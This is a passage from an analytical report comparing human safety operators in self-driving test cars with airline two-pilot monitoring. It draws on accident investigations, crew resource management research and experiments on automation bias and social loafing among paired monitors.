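Only General Motors clearly gave the second person part of the monitoring. Its *2018 Self-Driving Safety Report* (2018) calls this person "an extra set of eyes and ears" for monitoring and training. It also assigns any task that could interfere with the driver taking over to somebody else or to software. The driver speaks observations aloud, and the partner records them. *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Beene and Levin, 2019) reports that Cruise still used two people in November 2019.

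At Cruise, a driver who wanted to know whether the car had detected a cyclist up the street could ask the partner, who would look at the screen. This spared drivers the glances at the screen that Ryan Kelley, the former Uber operator, had found hard to resist when he worked alone. Asking works when the cyclist is several seconds away, but if the cyclist is closer, the driver should take over without asking.

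General Motors also rotated its crews periodically, giving consistency as the reason, while making sure that the two people were comfortable with each other. Rotation might also weaken the loyalties that made Waymo's operators reluctant to report a colleague, although strangers may find it harder to tell each other to put a phone away.

At Ford, Nissan and Zoox, the second person's stated job was to look at the computer. That person could still have glanced up and shouted a warning. *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, an essay by Brad Templeton on Brad Ideas, describes this as normal and says the software operator looks at the road fairly often. Templeton traces the two-person crew to Google and to earlier teams in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a US government contest for robot cars. The official job descriptions show that most of the companies were paying the second person chiefly for information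 about the software, so counting two-person crews overstates how many cars had two lookouts.

### When one operator might be enough

A simple argument supports Waymo's rule that mature software needs only one operator. Templeton suggests judging the car and its crew as one system, by multiplying how often the car needs help by how often the crew fails to give it. He estimates that ordinary human drivers have one accident reported to police every 500,000 miles. If every missed takeover caused such an accident, the car and its crew would match ordinary drivers at one missed takeover every 500,000 miles.

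In early 2018, Uber's target was a car that needed help once every 13 miles, or about 38,000 times in 500,000 miles. To match an ordinary driver, the crew of such a car can miss only one of those times. Templeton says Google or Waymo once reported a figure of 80,000 miles. A car that good needs help about six times in 500,000 miles, and its crew can miss one of the six. An operator who would be inadequate in the first car could be good enough in the second.

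This is probably the best case for solo testing, but it has two weaknesses. First, the miss rate isn't fixed, and an operator who takes over only every few months may miss far more than one in six. Templeton also recognizes this, and wonders whether there is a "valley of danger" in which a car is good enough to make its crew complacent but not good enough to run without them.

The other weakness is that the sum counts only the car's mistakes. In Mountain View, the operator created the danger by switching off a system that was working, and better software does not reduce that risk.

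### New cities

Waymo's 2018 rule required two people in the car in a new city, even with software that one person could supervise elsewhere, because the roads were unfamiliar. In 2022 Waymo still planned to use both one-person and two-person crews, and whether an operator could work alone depended on their experience and the software release.

Information about more recent crews mostly concerns the driver's seat. In August 2025 New York City allowed Waymo to test up to eight cars with a trained specialist behind the wheel, which a crew of one or two would satisfy. Zoox's own robotaxi has no steering wheel, so the company tests in new cities with ordinary SUVs that carry its sensors and a human driver. Neither fact shows whether someone also rides in the passenger seat. Waymo could defend using one person per car in a new city more easily now than in 2018, because it has since added cameras,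 remote raters and in-car questions. But those measures target fatigue, and the original reason for a second person in a new city was that the software might make more mistakes there.

### When the seat and the job come apart

In all of these crews, the person in the driver's seat was responsible for taking over, but some developers have given that responsibility to someone sitting elsewhere. According to The Information, the safety drivers in Waymo's most advanced cars generally sat in the passenger or back seat for about a year until the autumn of 2018. It reports that Waymo moved them back behind the wheel because of safety concerns, and that staff in remote control rooms, whom Waymo called "guardian angels", could also halt its test cars by pushing a button.

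In 2021, Cruise and Pony.ai tested cars in California with an empty driver's seat and an operator beside it. In *A secret weapon for self-driving car startups* (Jin, 2021), Pony.ai's chief executive, James Peng, said the operator had a red button to stop the car. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it also put an employee, called a safety monitor, in the front passenger seat. Riders' videos showed monitors keeping a hand on the door-release button, which many viewers took to be an emergency stop. The central touchscreen had commands for pulling over or stopping in the lane.

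Aurora, which makes self-driving systems for trucks, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with no driver in the spring of 2025. Within weeks PACCAR, which built the trucks, asked for a person in the driver's seat because the trucks contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed and moved an observer there from the back of the cab, but said the observer would not drive and its system would remain responsible for everything, including pulling over in an emergency.

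| | Seat | View | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai, 2021 | Front passenger | Road ahead | Red button that stops the car |
| Tesla in Austin, 2025 | Front passenger | Road ahead and the touchscreen | Commands to stop or pull over; no pedals |
| Aurora, 2025 | Driver's | Road ahead and mirrors | Wheel and pedals in reach, but no duty to drive |

A stop button removes the wait for the driver to understand the partner's warning, which is the weakest part of the warning. In the Tempe example, the average crew needed 3.0 seconds and had 2.8. A partner who pressed the button half a second after recognizing the danger would cut the total to 1.5 seconds, provided the button triggered full braking at once.

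But a button can only stop the car, which is much safer on a city street than on a highway, where a car that halts in its lane may be hit from behind. A monitor needs the wheel to swerve or to keep a truck in its lane. Tesla seems to have reached the same conclusion, since later in 2025 it put its monitors in the driver's seat for trips that used highways.

Aurora's observer sat in the driver's seat but was not responsible for driving. Such a person has less reason than a test operator to stay ready, and may hesitate to overrule a system that the company says can handle everything. From outside, however, the truck looked like any other with a driver, and a rule that only counted the people on board would not have distinguished between them.

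## The airline cockpit: one pilot flies, one monitors

In an airliner, as in a two-person test car, two trained people sit side by side and supervise a machine that does most of the steering. But airlines define the second person's job far more precisely than Uber did. Researchers have also sat in cockpits and counted how many mistakes crews catch.

### The two roles

*Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) is guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US airline regulator, on how two pilots should share the work. At any point in a flight, one is the pilot flying, who controls the aircraft's path by hand or through the autopilot. The other is the pilot monitoring, who tracks the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations from the intended path, and intervenes if necessary. The guidance is voluntary, and the FAA still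 listed it as active in 2026.

Either the captain or the first officer can fly while the other monitors. They usually swap roles on alternate flights, so the captain monitors the first officer on about half of them. The captain has the final say in either role.

Airlines used to call the second pilot the "pilot not flying". The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2003) replaced the term because it makes more sense to describe pilots by what they are doing. Accident data, studies of crews and pilots' own experience had all shown how much depends on the second pilot's monitoring, which the old name left out. Uber's title "event tagger" named a real duty, but one that had nothing to do with safety. Uber replaced it with "mission specialist", a title for the operators in both seats that didn't describe what either of them did.

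The FAA also wants airlines to keep the pilot flying free of distracting tasks, even when the autopilot is on. If that pilot has to do something distracting, they should first hand over control, with a spoken offer, a spoken acceptance and a short summary of what the aircraft is doing. Uber's lone operators had nobody to hand over to when the tablet prompted them for a tag.

### An approach, step by step

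The FAA included worked examples in the 2003 edition and removed many of them in 2017. One example covers an approach in which the instruments guide the aircraft toward the runway but no radio beam guides its descent. The crew descends to a minimum altitude and may go lower only if it can see the runway or its lights.

| Point in the approach | Pilot flying | Pilot monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing down | Asks for the first flap settings | Moves the flap lever |
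| 2.5 miles before the final descent | Asks for the landing gear, more flap and the landing checklist | Lowers the gear, moves the flap lever, starts the checklist |
| Half a mile before the final descent | Asks for landing flaps | Moves the flap lever |
| Start of the final descent | Selects a rate of descent or asks for one | Sets the rate if asked, then watches the descent |
| 1,000 feet above the airport | Checks the altitude and whether the approach is stable | Calls "1,000 feet" |
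| 100 feet above the minimum altitude | Checks the altitude | Calls "100 above", then divides attention between the instruments and the view outside |
| Minimum altitude | Asks for the altitude to climb to if the landing fails | Calls "minimums" and sets that altitude |
| Runway in view | Calls "landing" | Calls "runway in sight", then watches speed and rate of descent |
| Runway not in view | Calls "go-around" | Calls "missed approach point, no contact" |

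Besides watching, the pilot monitoring moves the gear and flap levers, reads the checklist and usually talks to air traffic control. Moving the levers and reading the checklist are part of flying the aircraft, and they help that pilot follow what it is about to do. Uber's taggers also had a second job, but typing about something that happened half a mile back gave them no information about the road ahead.

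When the aircraft is in cloud, the crew decides at the 1,000-foot call whether to continue the approach. By then the aircraft should be on the correct track at an acceptable speed, with its gear and flaps set for landing, and descending at no more than 1,000 feet a minute. If it isn't, the crew should go around, which means breaking off the approach and climbing away. The FAA suggests that crews plan to go around on every approach and land only if conditions allow. A test car has the opposite default, because its software keeps driving until someone intervenes.

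Because the calls are fixed, the pilot flying also notices when one is missing, which provides a check on the monitoring pilot. A pilot who has descended to 900 feet without hearing "1,000" has reason to suspect that the other pilot is distracted. The FAA lists missed call-outs among the signs that a crew member's performance is slipping, along with silence and a fixation on one thing. By contrast, a drowsy Uber tagger who said nothing would have seemed much like an alert one with nothing to report.

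### When a call-out gets no answer

The FAA gives an example from an approach along an electronic descent path. An instrument shows, on a scale of dots, how far the aircraft is above or below the path. The pilot monitoring calls "1-dot high", and the pilot flying answers "correcting" and brings the aircraft back to the path.

If the pilot flying doesn't respond, the pilot monitoring calls again. After two unanswered challenges, the pilot monitoring may say "I have control, going around", take over and climb away. Airlines are supposed to write down in advance how large a deviation calls for a challenge, what words to use and how forcefully, and when to take over. The two-challenge rule is partly meant to catch what pilots call subtle incapacitation, when a colleague sits upright and looks normal but is no longer functioning. Waymo's sleeping operator in Mountain View was in roughly that condition.

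If the pilot monitoring makes two one-second calls, waits two seconds for an answer after each, and needs two more seconds to take over, the sequence lasts eight seconds. An airliner descending at a typical 700 feet a minute loses about 93 feet in that time, so a crew that starts at 1,000 feet finishes with more than 900 feet left. In Tempe, the car's sensors had not yet detected Elaine Herzberg eight seconds before impact.

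Crews work differently in emergencies that leave only seconds to act. If the ground proximity system sounds a "pull up" warning at night or in cloud, in the 2003 example, the pilot flying disconnects the autopilot, applies full thrust and raises the nose, all from memory. The pilot monitoring calls out any missed steps and reads out the height, for example "300 feet descending". The pilots don't challenge each other or wait for a reply. When time is that short, the second pilot supports an action the first has already begun, usually in response to an automatic warning.

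### From Eastern 401 to crew resource management

On December 29, 1972, Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 was approaching Miami when the light that confirms the nose wheel is down failed to come on because it had burnt out. The crew leveled off at 2,000 feet, switched on the autopilot and tried to find the problem. Somebody probably bumped the control column, which released the autopilot's hold on the altitude, and the aircraft began to sink so gently that nobody felt it. A chime warned of the change in altitude, but nobody reacted. A controller saw a reading of 900 feet and asked how things were coming along, but did not mention the altitude. The aircraft hit the Everglades, and about 100 of the 176 people on board died.

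The NTSB blamed the crew's failure to watch the instruments during the last four minutes of the flight. Two pilots, a flight engineer and an airline maintenance specialist were all working on the light, in the cockpit or in the bay beneath it.

The crew of United Airlines Flight 173 failed in another way. On December 28, 1978, they heard a thump as the landing gear came down near Portland, Oregon, and one of the gear lights stayed dark. The captain circled for about an hour while he worked on the problem and had the cabin prepared for an emergency landing. The first officer and the flight engineer both mentioned the fuel, but neither told him plainly that they had to land at once. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb, killing ten of the 189 people on board. The NTSB faulted the captain, but also found that the other two had either not fully grasped the danger or not got their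 concern across. It recommended training captains to listen and junior crew members to assert themselves.

Crew resource management (CRM) training, which followed a 1979 NASA workshop on the subject, teaches crews to share tasks, speak up and cross-check one another. *The evolution of Crew Resource Management training in commercial aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) divides its history into five generations. United began the first in 1981. According to Psych Safety's summary of the paper, which has the same title, United's course borrowed heavily from corporate management training and included psychological tests and games unrelated to flying. Pilots dismissed it as charm school. After a second NASA workshop in 1986, the courses dealt more with flying, and the C in CRM changed from "cockpit" to "crew".

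In the third generation, airlines extended the training to flight attendants, dispatchers and others. In the fourth, they wrote specific behaviors into checklists and procedures, so that procedure, and not only training, called for cross-checking. The fifth generation starts from the premise that pilots will always make errors. Helmreich and colleagues describe CRM behaviors as countermeasures that help a crew avoid errors, trap the ones it makes and limit the consequences of those it doesn't trap.

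US airlines have had to train pilots in crew resource management (CRM) since 1998. The training still emphasizes error and now also covers threats from outside the cockpit, such as bad weather or a confusing clearance. Much of it takes place in simulators, where a full crew flies a realistic trip and then reviews it with an instructor. The FAA recommends that pilots practice calling out deviations at different levels of assertiveness, learn which phases of flight leave the least time to correct a mistake, and stay involved by mentally flying the aircraft while the autopilot or the other pilot controls it. Uber's instruction to hover over the wheel and brake had a similar purpose, but an operator can hover without thinking about the road.

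In 1994 the NTSB proposed that the pilot flying should sometimes make a deliberate mistake in the simulator to give the pilot monitoring something to catch, since a competent pilot may not make a real one. A developer could do the same for the second operator on a closed course by having the driver look at a phone or let the car run a stop sign.

### What reviews of the training found

Helmreich and colleagues judged CRM training by pilots' attitudes and by how crews behaved in flight. They thought accident rates were unusable because airline accidents are so rare, and courses differ so much, that no comparison over a few years could show an effect. They reported improvements in both attitudes and behavior, but also found that some pilots rejected the training and that it did not carry over well from one national culture to another.

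In *Team training in the skies* (2001), Salas, Burke and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of crew resource management (CRM) training. They looked at whether trainees liked the course, whether they learned from it, whether they behaved differently afterward, and whether the organization got better results. They found generally positive results on the first three, but too little evidence on the fourth, which for an airline means safety. They concluded that the training's impact "cannot be truly determined" without more and better evaluations.

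Later work did not resolve this. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), an update of that review, again described the training's true impact in aviation as undetermined, while other high-risk fields were adopting it. In *Crew resource management training effectiveness*, O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues pooled 16 studies and found large effects on attitudes and behavior and a medium effect on knowledge. Trainees rated the courses about 4 out of 5. None of these four measures covered accidents or errors in ordinary flying.

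The audit agency of the US Congress, now the Government Accountability Office, instead looked for missing CRM in accidents. It examined 169 accidents at major airlines between 1983 and 1995 and found that pilots' performance partly caused about 30 percent of them. In at least a third of those, or about 15 accidents, the pilots had not used CRM principles correctly. This shows that poor teamwork accompanies some accidents, but not that a CRM course would have prevented them, and many of those pilots may have taken one.

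There is therefore good evidence that CRM training improves how crews behave, but little evidence that it reduces accidents. A developer that trained its test crews in communication, as Uber did after the crash, could reasonably expect them to communicate better, but could only guess how many collisions that would prevent. The effect may also wear off. In 1994 the NTSB passed on an FAA warning that pilots' attitudes tend to return to what they were before the training if airlines don't repeat it.

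### Errors that nobody challenged

A 1994 NTSB study examined 37 major accidents at US airlines between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions had played a part. Investigators identified 302 errors, with a median of seven per accident. Seventy of these were failures to monitor or challenge, meaning that one crew member made a mistake and another did not catch it or did not speak up. Such failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. In 53 of the 70 cases, the NTSB had named the unchallenged mistake as a cause of the accident.

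The records could not show whether the silent pilot had missed the error or had noticed it and kept quiet. Eastern 401 is an example of the first and United 173 arguably of the second. A pilot who misses an error needs better monitoring habits, while one who notices it and stays quiet needs permission, or a rule, to speak.

Crews failed to challenge 11 of 73 procedural errors, such as skipping a checklist, but 28 of 51 tactical decision errors, such as continuing an approach that the crew should have abandoned. Most of those 28 were omissions, where the pilot flying failed to do something. The NTSB thought omissions were hard to challenge because they don't draw attention. There may be no clear moment to object, so a colleague waits, hoping that the pilot will act.

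A test operator's typical failure is also an omission, namely not braking. A partner who sees a pedestrian ahead doesn't know whether the driver has seen her too and is about to slow down. Waiting another second to find out seems polite, but in a car it may use up most of the time available.

Rank seems to matter as well. The captain was flying in 30 of the 37 accidents, although captains fly only about half of all flights. Captains often take the difficult flights themselves, so bad weather and other circumstances could explain some of this. When the NTSB excluded accidents with such circumstances, the captain was flying in 13 of the remaining 15. If captains and first officers were equally likely to be flying, the captain would be flying in 13 or more of 15 accidents less than once in 250 times. The NTSB drew no conclusion from the figure, but one possible explanation is that a first officer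 corrects a captain less readily than a captain corrects a first officer.

Crews on their first day together were also overrepresented in the accidents. They accounted for 11 of the 15 accidents with the relevant records, but the NTSB estimated that they made up only 7 to 30 percent of crews at the two airlines that supplied figures. A 1986 NASA simulator study also found that crews who had recently flown together made fewer serious errors. These findings are some evidence against rotating crews, as General Motors did with its test drivers.

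The study covers only flights that crashed, so it can't show how often monitoring works. If a first officer says "we're too low" and the captain climbs, the flight lands normally and the NTSB has no crash to investigate.

### Sixty flights from the jump seat

For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Berman rode in the cockpit's spare seat on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines and recorded every deviation from written procedure he could see, however small. He counted 899, an average of 15 per flight, and the crews caught or discussed only 18 percent of them.

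That average hides large differences between types of deviation:

| Type of deviation | Observed | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Poor coordination between the crew and air traffic control | 33 | 25 |
| Wrong setting on the panel that directs the autopilot | 18 | 14 |
| Aircraft system set up incorrectly | 62 | 32 |
| Late or missing call-out | 211 | 12 |
| Omitted verification | 113 | 1 |

Pilots caught mistakes that soon had visible results. A controller will query a wrong read-back, and a wrong heading entry will turn the aircraft the wrong way. A missing call-out has no immediate result, so the other pilot hardly ever mentioned it. Dismukes and Berman were not surprised that pilots rarely caught lapses in monitoring, because monitoring is the last line of defense. They credit that idea to work by Robert Sumwalt, the former airline pilot who later chaired the NTSB's hearing on the Tempe crash.

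The 18 percent figure probably makes pilots look worse than they are. Most of the deviations were trivial, and 140 were late or missing "1,000 feet to go" calls, after which the autopilot usually leveled the aircraft off correctly. Pilots may also let small deviations pass to keep the cockpit friendly. Other researchers found higher rates, 36 percent in one set of airline observations and 63 percent in a simulator, perhaps because they recorded fewer minor slips. The pilots in the 18 percent study, though, knew an observer was sitting behind them and may have been more careful than usual.

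Some of what pilots missed was serious. Berman saw 11 unstable approaches on which the pilot monitoring omitted required calls, and on eight of them the aircraft was still unstable past the point by which the crew should have abandoned the approach. All 11 approaches ended safely. On 31 flights that the researchers examined for consequences, 89 percent of deviations had no discernible effect, and 9 percent put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as the wrong speed or configuration.

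When monitoring, captains caught 27.9 percent of the other pilot's deviations and first officers caught 12.1 percent. Captains are usually more experienced and may notice more, but the gap fits the pattern in the accidents the NTSB investigated. As far as the records show, Uber's test operators had the same rank, which removes one reason for an operator not to speak up but also means neither had the authority to give the other an order.

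Airlines can tolerate a low catch rate from the second pilot because altitude alerts, ground proximity warnings, controllers and the autopilot also guard against errors. The driver in Tempe had almost no such backup.

### When both pilots are wrong together

Two people can also make the same mistake at the same time. On August 14, 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 climbed out of Larnaca, Cyprus, without pressurizing its cabin. A horn sounded, but the 737 used the same horn to warn of a wrong takeoff setting on the ground and low cabin pressure in the air, and the pilots had mostly heard it on the ground. Neither recognized the problem, according to an article by Berman and Dismukes for the Flight Safety Foundation, and both lost consciousness from lack of oxygen. The autopilot kept the plane flying until the fuel ran out over Greece, and all 121 people on board died.

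A second pilot helped little there because both pilots had the same training and expectation. Two test operators on a familiar loop can likewise share a false expectation.

Northwest Airlines Flight 188 is a closer parallel to what happened in Tempe. On October 21, 2009, an Airbus A320 flying from San Diego to Minneapolis flew more than 100 miles past its destination. The pilots had taken out their personal laptops, against company policy, and the first officer was explaining a new system for bidding on work schedules. They were out of contact with controllers for about 77 minutes. They realized where they were after a flight attendant called the cockpit to ask when they would land, then turned back and landed safely. The FAA revoked both pilots' licenses.

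Nobody was hurt, largely because an airliner in cruise can stay on course for an hour with nobody watching, which a self-driving test car can't safely do for even ten seconds. The crew had two qualified pilots, defined roles, full authority and years of CRM, but none of this prevented the lapse, because both pilots were caught up in the same distraction. Talking is supposed to keep a crew alert, but here it probably kept them awake and focused on a laptop. The person who interrupted them was outside the cockpit and not part of the conversation, much like the remote staff who check on Waymo's operators by video.

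### The cockpit and the test car

The table compares Uber's two-person crews with an airline crew on the features that might make a second person useful.

| | Airline cockpit | Uber pair, until autumn 2017 | Uber pair, from December 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to correct a mistake | Usually minutes, sometimes seconds | Usually seconds | Usually seconds, but more of them at 25 mph |
| Second person's duty to monitor | Main job | Watched for abnormal driving by the car; no listed duty to look for pedestrians | Official duty, alongside tagging |
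| Qualifications | Both pilots can fly the aircraft | Same course for both seats | Passenger-seat operator trained as a mission specialist, like the driver |
| Fixed call-outs | Exact words at set points, with expected replies | Called out road signs | Trained to communicate with the driver |
| Controls | Full set at each seat | Driver's side, plus the shared red knob | Driver's side |
| Taking over | After two unanswered challenges | Not possible without changing seats | Not possible without changing seats |

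Time is probably the most important difference between the cockpit and the test car. In the 3.9 seconds between the Tempe car leaving the curve and hitting Herzberg, an airliner on a normal approach would have descended about 45 feet. Eastern 401's crew had several minutes to look at an altimeter, and United 173's had about an hour to discuss fuel. Both crews failed, but modestly better monitoring could have saved the aircraft. A test crew that speaks and responds perfectly may still not have time to avoid a crash.

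Having controls at both seats matters most when time is short. A pilot monitoring who sees the aircraft sinking can call it out, wait for a response, and then act on the controls. Uber's co-pilot could only call out a problem and rely on the driver to act.

It is unclear whether any developer gave a second operator sitting beside a driver a brake or stop button. Pony.ai's operators had a stop button, but they sat next to an empty driver's seat. Pennsylvania asked for an off switch, but it would not have braked the car. If both people in a test car could brake, they would also need to settle who was in charge. Pilots do this by saying "I have control".

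Uber's two operators were already equally qualified, as in an airline cockpit. A tagger who had passed the three-week course knew what the driver should be doing and could have driven the car back to base. That helps when a driver is ill or falling asleep, but it wouldn't have given a tagger any more time to warn of a pedestrian.

Fixed call-outs are the cockpit feature that a test crew could most easily copy. The co-pilot's old duty of reading out road signs came close. If the driver had to answer each sign, as a pilot flying answers "1-dot high", the co-pilot would know after two unanswered calls that the driver had stopped paying attention. Uber's post-crash training may have included something similar, but the NTSB's report doesn't give any phrases. One drawback is that a loop with forty signs would require forty calls a lap, and crews would soon answer by reflex. One of the most common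 checklist deviations Dismukes and Berman saw was pilots giving the correct response without looking at the item.

Procedures can also make monitoring worse. One airline required an announcement to passengers as the aircraft passed 10,000 feet, which distracted one pilot just when controllers were likely to change the frequency and altitude. The airline dropped the rule once it saw the effect, according to the FAA. Uber's prompt to tag the event after a takeover was just as badly timed. Giving the tagging back to a co-pilot didn't fully solve the problem, because a co-pilot who tags straight after a takeover is looking down while the driver handles whatever caused it.

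The studies of airline monitoring did not add or remove these features one at a time, so ranking them is a matter of judgment. Time and a second set of controls seem to be the main reasons a monitoring pilot can save an aircraft. Uber's pairs had neither, before or after the crash, except for the extra seconds that a lower speed limit gave them. In 2018 Uber added a duty to monitor and training in how to speak up. Airline pilots have both and still leave many errors unchallenged.

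A co-pilot has time to challenge a driver twice for watching a phone, but not when a pedestrian is in the road. A developer could adopt the airline rule for phone use without changing the car. The co-pilot would say "eyes up", repeat it if nothing changed, and then tell the driver to pull over and swap seats. With a written rule, both people would know that the job requires the co-pilot to object, so the co-pilot would not have to decide whether objecting is rude. The rule would not guarantee that anyone spoke. Airline pilots have had such rules for decades, yet they made 211 call-outs late or not at all on the 60 flights that Berman watched.

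## Experiments on paired and solo monitors

Berman's 60 flights showed how many errors two airline pilots let pass, but not how many the second pilot prevented, because nobody flew those aircraft alone. Psychologists have compared one monitor with two in laboratories, mostly using students at simulated control panels. Two people watching the same automated system did no better than one in several experiments and much better in others. The results seem to depend mainly on how well one person does alone and on whether each partner expects the other to check.

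### The arithmetic of a second watcher

Engineers duplicate important components because two independent failures rarely happen together. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, give the standard example of two independent components that each fail one time in ten, so both fail together one time in a hundred. Two people in the same car aren't independent, because glare, for example, can hide a pedestrian from both.

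Suppose each person misses a hazard with probability p, and their misses correlate by r. Both miss it with probability

p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that two unrelated lapses coincide, and the second is the extra chance that comes from shared causes. When r is 1, the two people always miss the same hazards, so the sum is p, the same as for one person.

If two watchers would each miss 20 percent of hazards alone, both will miss the same hazard 4 percent of the time when their misses are independent, and 12 percent of the time when their misses have a correlation of 0.5. These inputs are hypothetical and illustrate the calculation, so they are not estimates for any real crew.

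Sharing the job may also make each person less careful. Two independent watchers still do better than one who misses 20 percent of hazards, as long as each of them misses less than about 45 percent, because 0.45 × 0.45 is about 0.2. But this calculation assumes that a hazard is dealt with as soon as either person sees it, and in a test car usually only the driver can brake. If each person independently misses 20 percent of hazards, and q is the chance that a partner's call-out leads to action in time, the pair fails with probability 0.2 × (1 − 0.8q). This is because the driver has to miss the hazard and the partner has to either miss it too or call it out without effect. If half of the call-outs work (q = 0.5), the pair fails 12 percent of the time.

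Both problems can occur together. The chance that the driver misses a hazard and the partner sees it is p(1 − p)(1 − r), so the pair fails with probability p − q(1 − r)·p(1 − p). The last column of the table shows the individual miss rate at which the pair does no better than a lone watcher who misses 20 percent of hazards.

| Correlation between misses | Call-outs that work | Hazards the pair fails to handle | Individual miss rate that cancels the benefit |
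|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 4% | 45% |
| 0.5 | All | 12% | 31% |
| 0 | Half | 12% | 31% |
| 0.5 | Half | 16% | 25% |

In the last row, a small loss of effort cancels the benefit of a second person. If each person misses 25 percent of hazards instead of 20, the pair gives no more protection than one person working alone.

The value of q also depends on the kind of lapse. In the Tempe crash, q would probably have been low for a warning about Herzberg but might have been close to 1 for an objection to the operator's phone use.

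Cymek and colleagues cite a 2004 calculation by Sagan, in work on nuclear security guards. Sagan assumed that social loafing cuts individual reliability by about 15 percent with each added person. In his calculation, crews of two or three were more reliable than one person, but larger crews eventually became less reliable.

### Pairs with a faulty aid

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other information. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid didn't signal it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the aid's advice although other instruments contradict it. The Tempe operator's failure was closer to an omission error, because no alert came in time.

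The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied both errors with a desktop flight simulation, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed marked points on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. An automated aid announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told the students that the aid was quite reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges and map were always right.

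In one experiment with 80 students, some had the aid and others did not. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it, although both groups had all the information on screen. The aid still helped overall. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 events, and the others to about 84. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the task also tended to make more errors.

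Skitka and Mosier then tested whether a second person would help. They divided 144 students into 48 pairs and 48 one-person crews. In the pairs, the pilot handled the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot had to help monitor the displays while working through 75 two-digit multiplications, which stood in for navigation and radio work. Over four flights, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

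*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) reports an experiment in which crews made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, each out of a possible six. Having a second person made no significant difference to either number. The paper describes pairs and individuals as equally likely to miss events that the aid didn't announce.

The experiment was large enough to rule out a big benefit. If one person misses 1.85 events out of six, or 31 percent, two people who watched independently and communicated perfectly would both miss about 10 percent, or 0.6 events. Given how much the crews varied, that difference of about 1.3 events would have stood out. A smaller benefit, such as half an event, could easily have gone undetected.

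Like Uber's event taggers, the co-pilots had paperwork to do and could respond to a problem only by telling the pilot. A partner with nothing to do but watch might have been more useful. As Cymek and colleagues point out, the experiment also did not measure how carefully each person monitored, so nobody can tell whether the co-pilots slacked off, were too busy with the sums, or spoke up and got no response.

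The researchers also tried training. Students who learned about automation bias averaged 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.84 for those given the ordinary instructions and 3.31 for those told they must verify all of the aid's output. Neither the training nor the stricter instructions reduced omission errors, which matter more for a test operator. An on-screen reminder to verify had no effect on either kind of error.

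NASA ran a companion simulation with professional pilots, apparently the one that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 2001 as *Aircrews and Automation Bias*. The pilots made the same kinds of error even though they worked in pairs. According to Skitka, every crew had two people, so measuring any benefit from the second pilot requires comparison with other experiments. Later papers nonetheless cite the simulation as evidence that teams are no better than individuals.

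### Social loafing

Psychologists first documented social loafing in simple physical tasks. People pulled less hard on a rope or clapped more quietly in a group than alone. Social loafing also affects watching. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

Company can have the opposite effect. People often do simple, well-practiced tasks better when someone else is present, which psychologists call social facilitation. Supervising a self-driving car on a familiar loop is arguably such a task, so a psychologist could reasonably have predicted either result.

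In *Human Redundancy in Automation Monitoring* (2007), Domeinski, Wagner and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin tested loafing directly by counting how often people checked an automated system. People who thought a crewmate was monitoring the same system checked it significantly less than people who thought they were monitoring alone, and were more likely to miss its failures. But the people working alone checked almost everything, so the experiment left little room for a pair to do better.

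Cymek, Jahn and Manzey compared solo and paired monitors using 36 people, nearly all students, at a simulated chemical plant. Each person did mental arithmetic to order supplies, opened and closed valves to change the coolant, and supervised an automated system that diagnosed conditions in a series of reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis, the person had to start clicking on two readings within five seconds. Some people did all three tasks alone, while others shared only the supervision with a partner at the next workstation. A partition separated the partners, and they were not allowed to talk.

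Over about 48 minutes, the system made 144 diagnoses, all correct. The last row of this table shows calculated rather than observed performance for two people, assuming each independently checked as much as the lone participants did.

| | Diagnoses fully checked, of 144 | Left unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Person working alone | 112 | 32 |
| One member of a pair | 85 | 59 |
| Pair, counting a check by either | 125 | 19 |
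| Two people without loafing (calculated) | 137 | 7 |

People with a partner each did about a quarter less checking than people working alone, a statistically significant difference. Pairs left 40 percent fewer diagnoses unchecked than lone participants did, but that difference was not significant, and Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can cancel the gain from a second person. That conclusion is strong for such a small experiment, because a sample of 36 can't distinguish a real benefit of that size from chance.

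More worryingly, pairs were clearly ahead only in the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone checked a little more as they got used to the task, people with a partner checked a little less, and most of the pairs' lead disappeared. Uber's shifts were at least ten times as long as the experiment. People with partners also didn't rate their own motivation or performance significantly lower than people working alone did, so a crew might not notice its own loafing.

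Cymek's two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested whether people caught automation failures. People who shared the monitoring and expected to learn only their team's result found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners' combined result was no better than one person's. Partners who expected to learn their individual results afterward checked the automation and detected failures about as well as people working alone, and together they did better than one person. Manzey, Boehme and Schöbel had found in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013) that expecting individual feedback reduced loafing.

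### When pairs do better

Pairs have done better in newer experiments. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested people who inspected the same images one after the other, as two radiologists do with mammograms. The participants searched 320 blurry images for a rare letter E, which they could see only by moving a sharpening tool over it. In the first experiment, with 60 people, neither partner saw what the other had marked.

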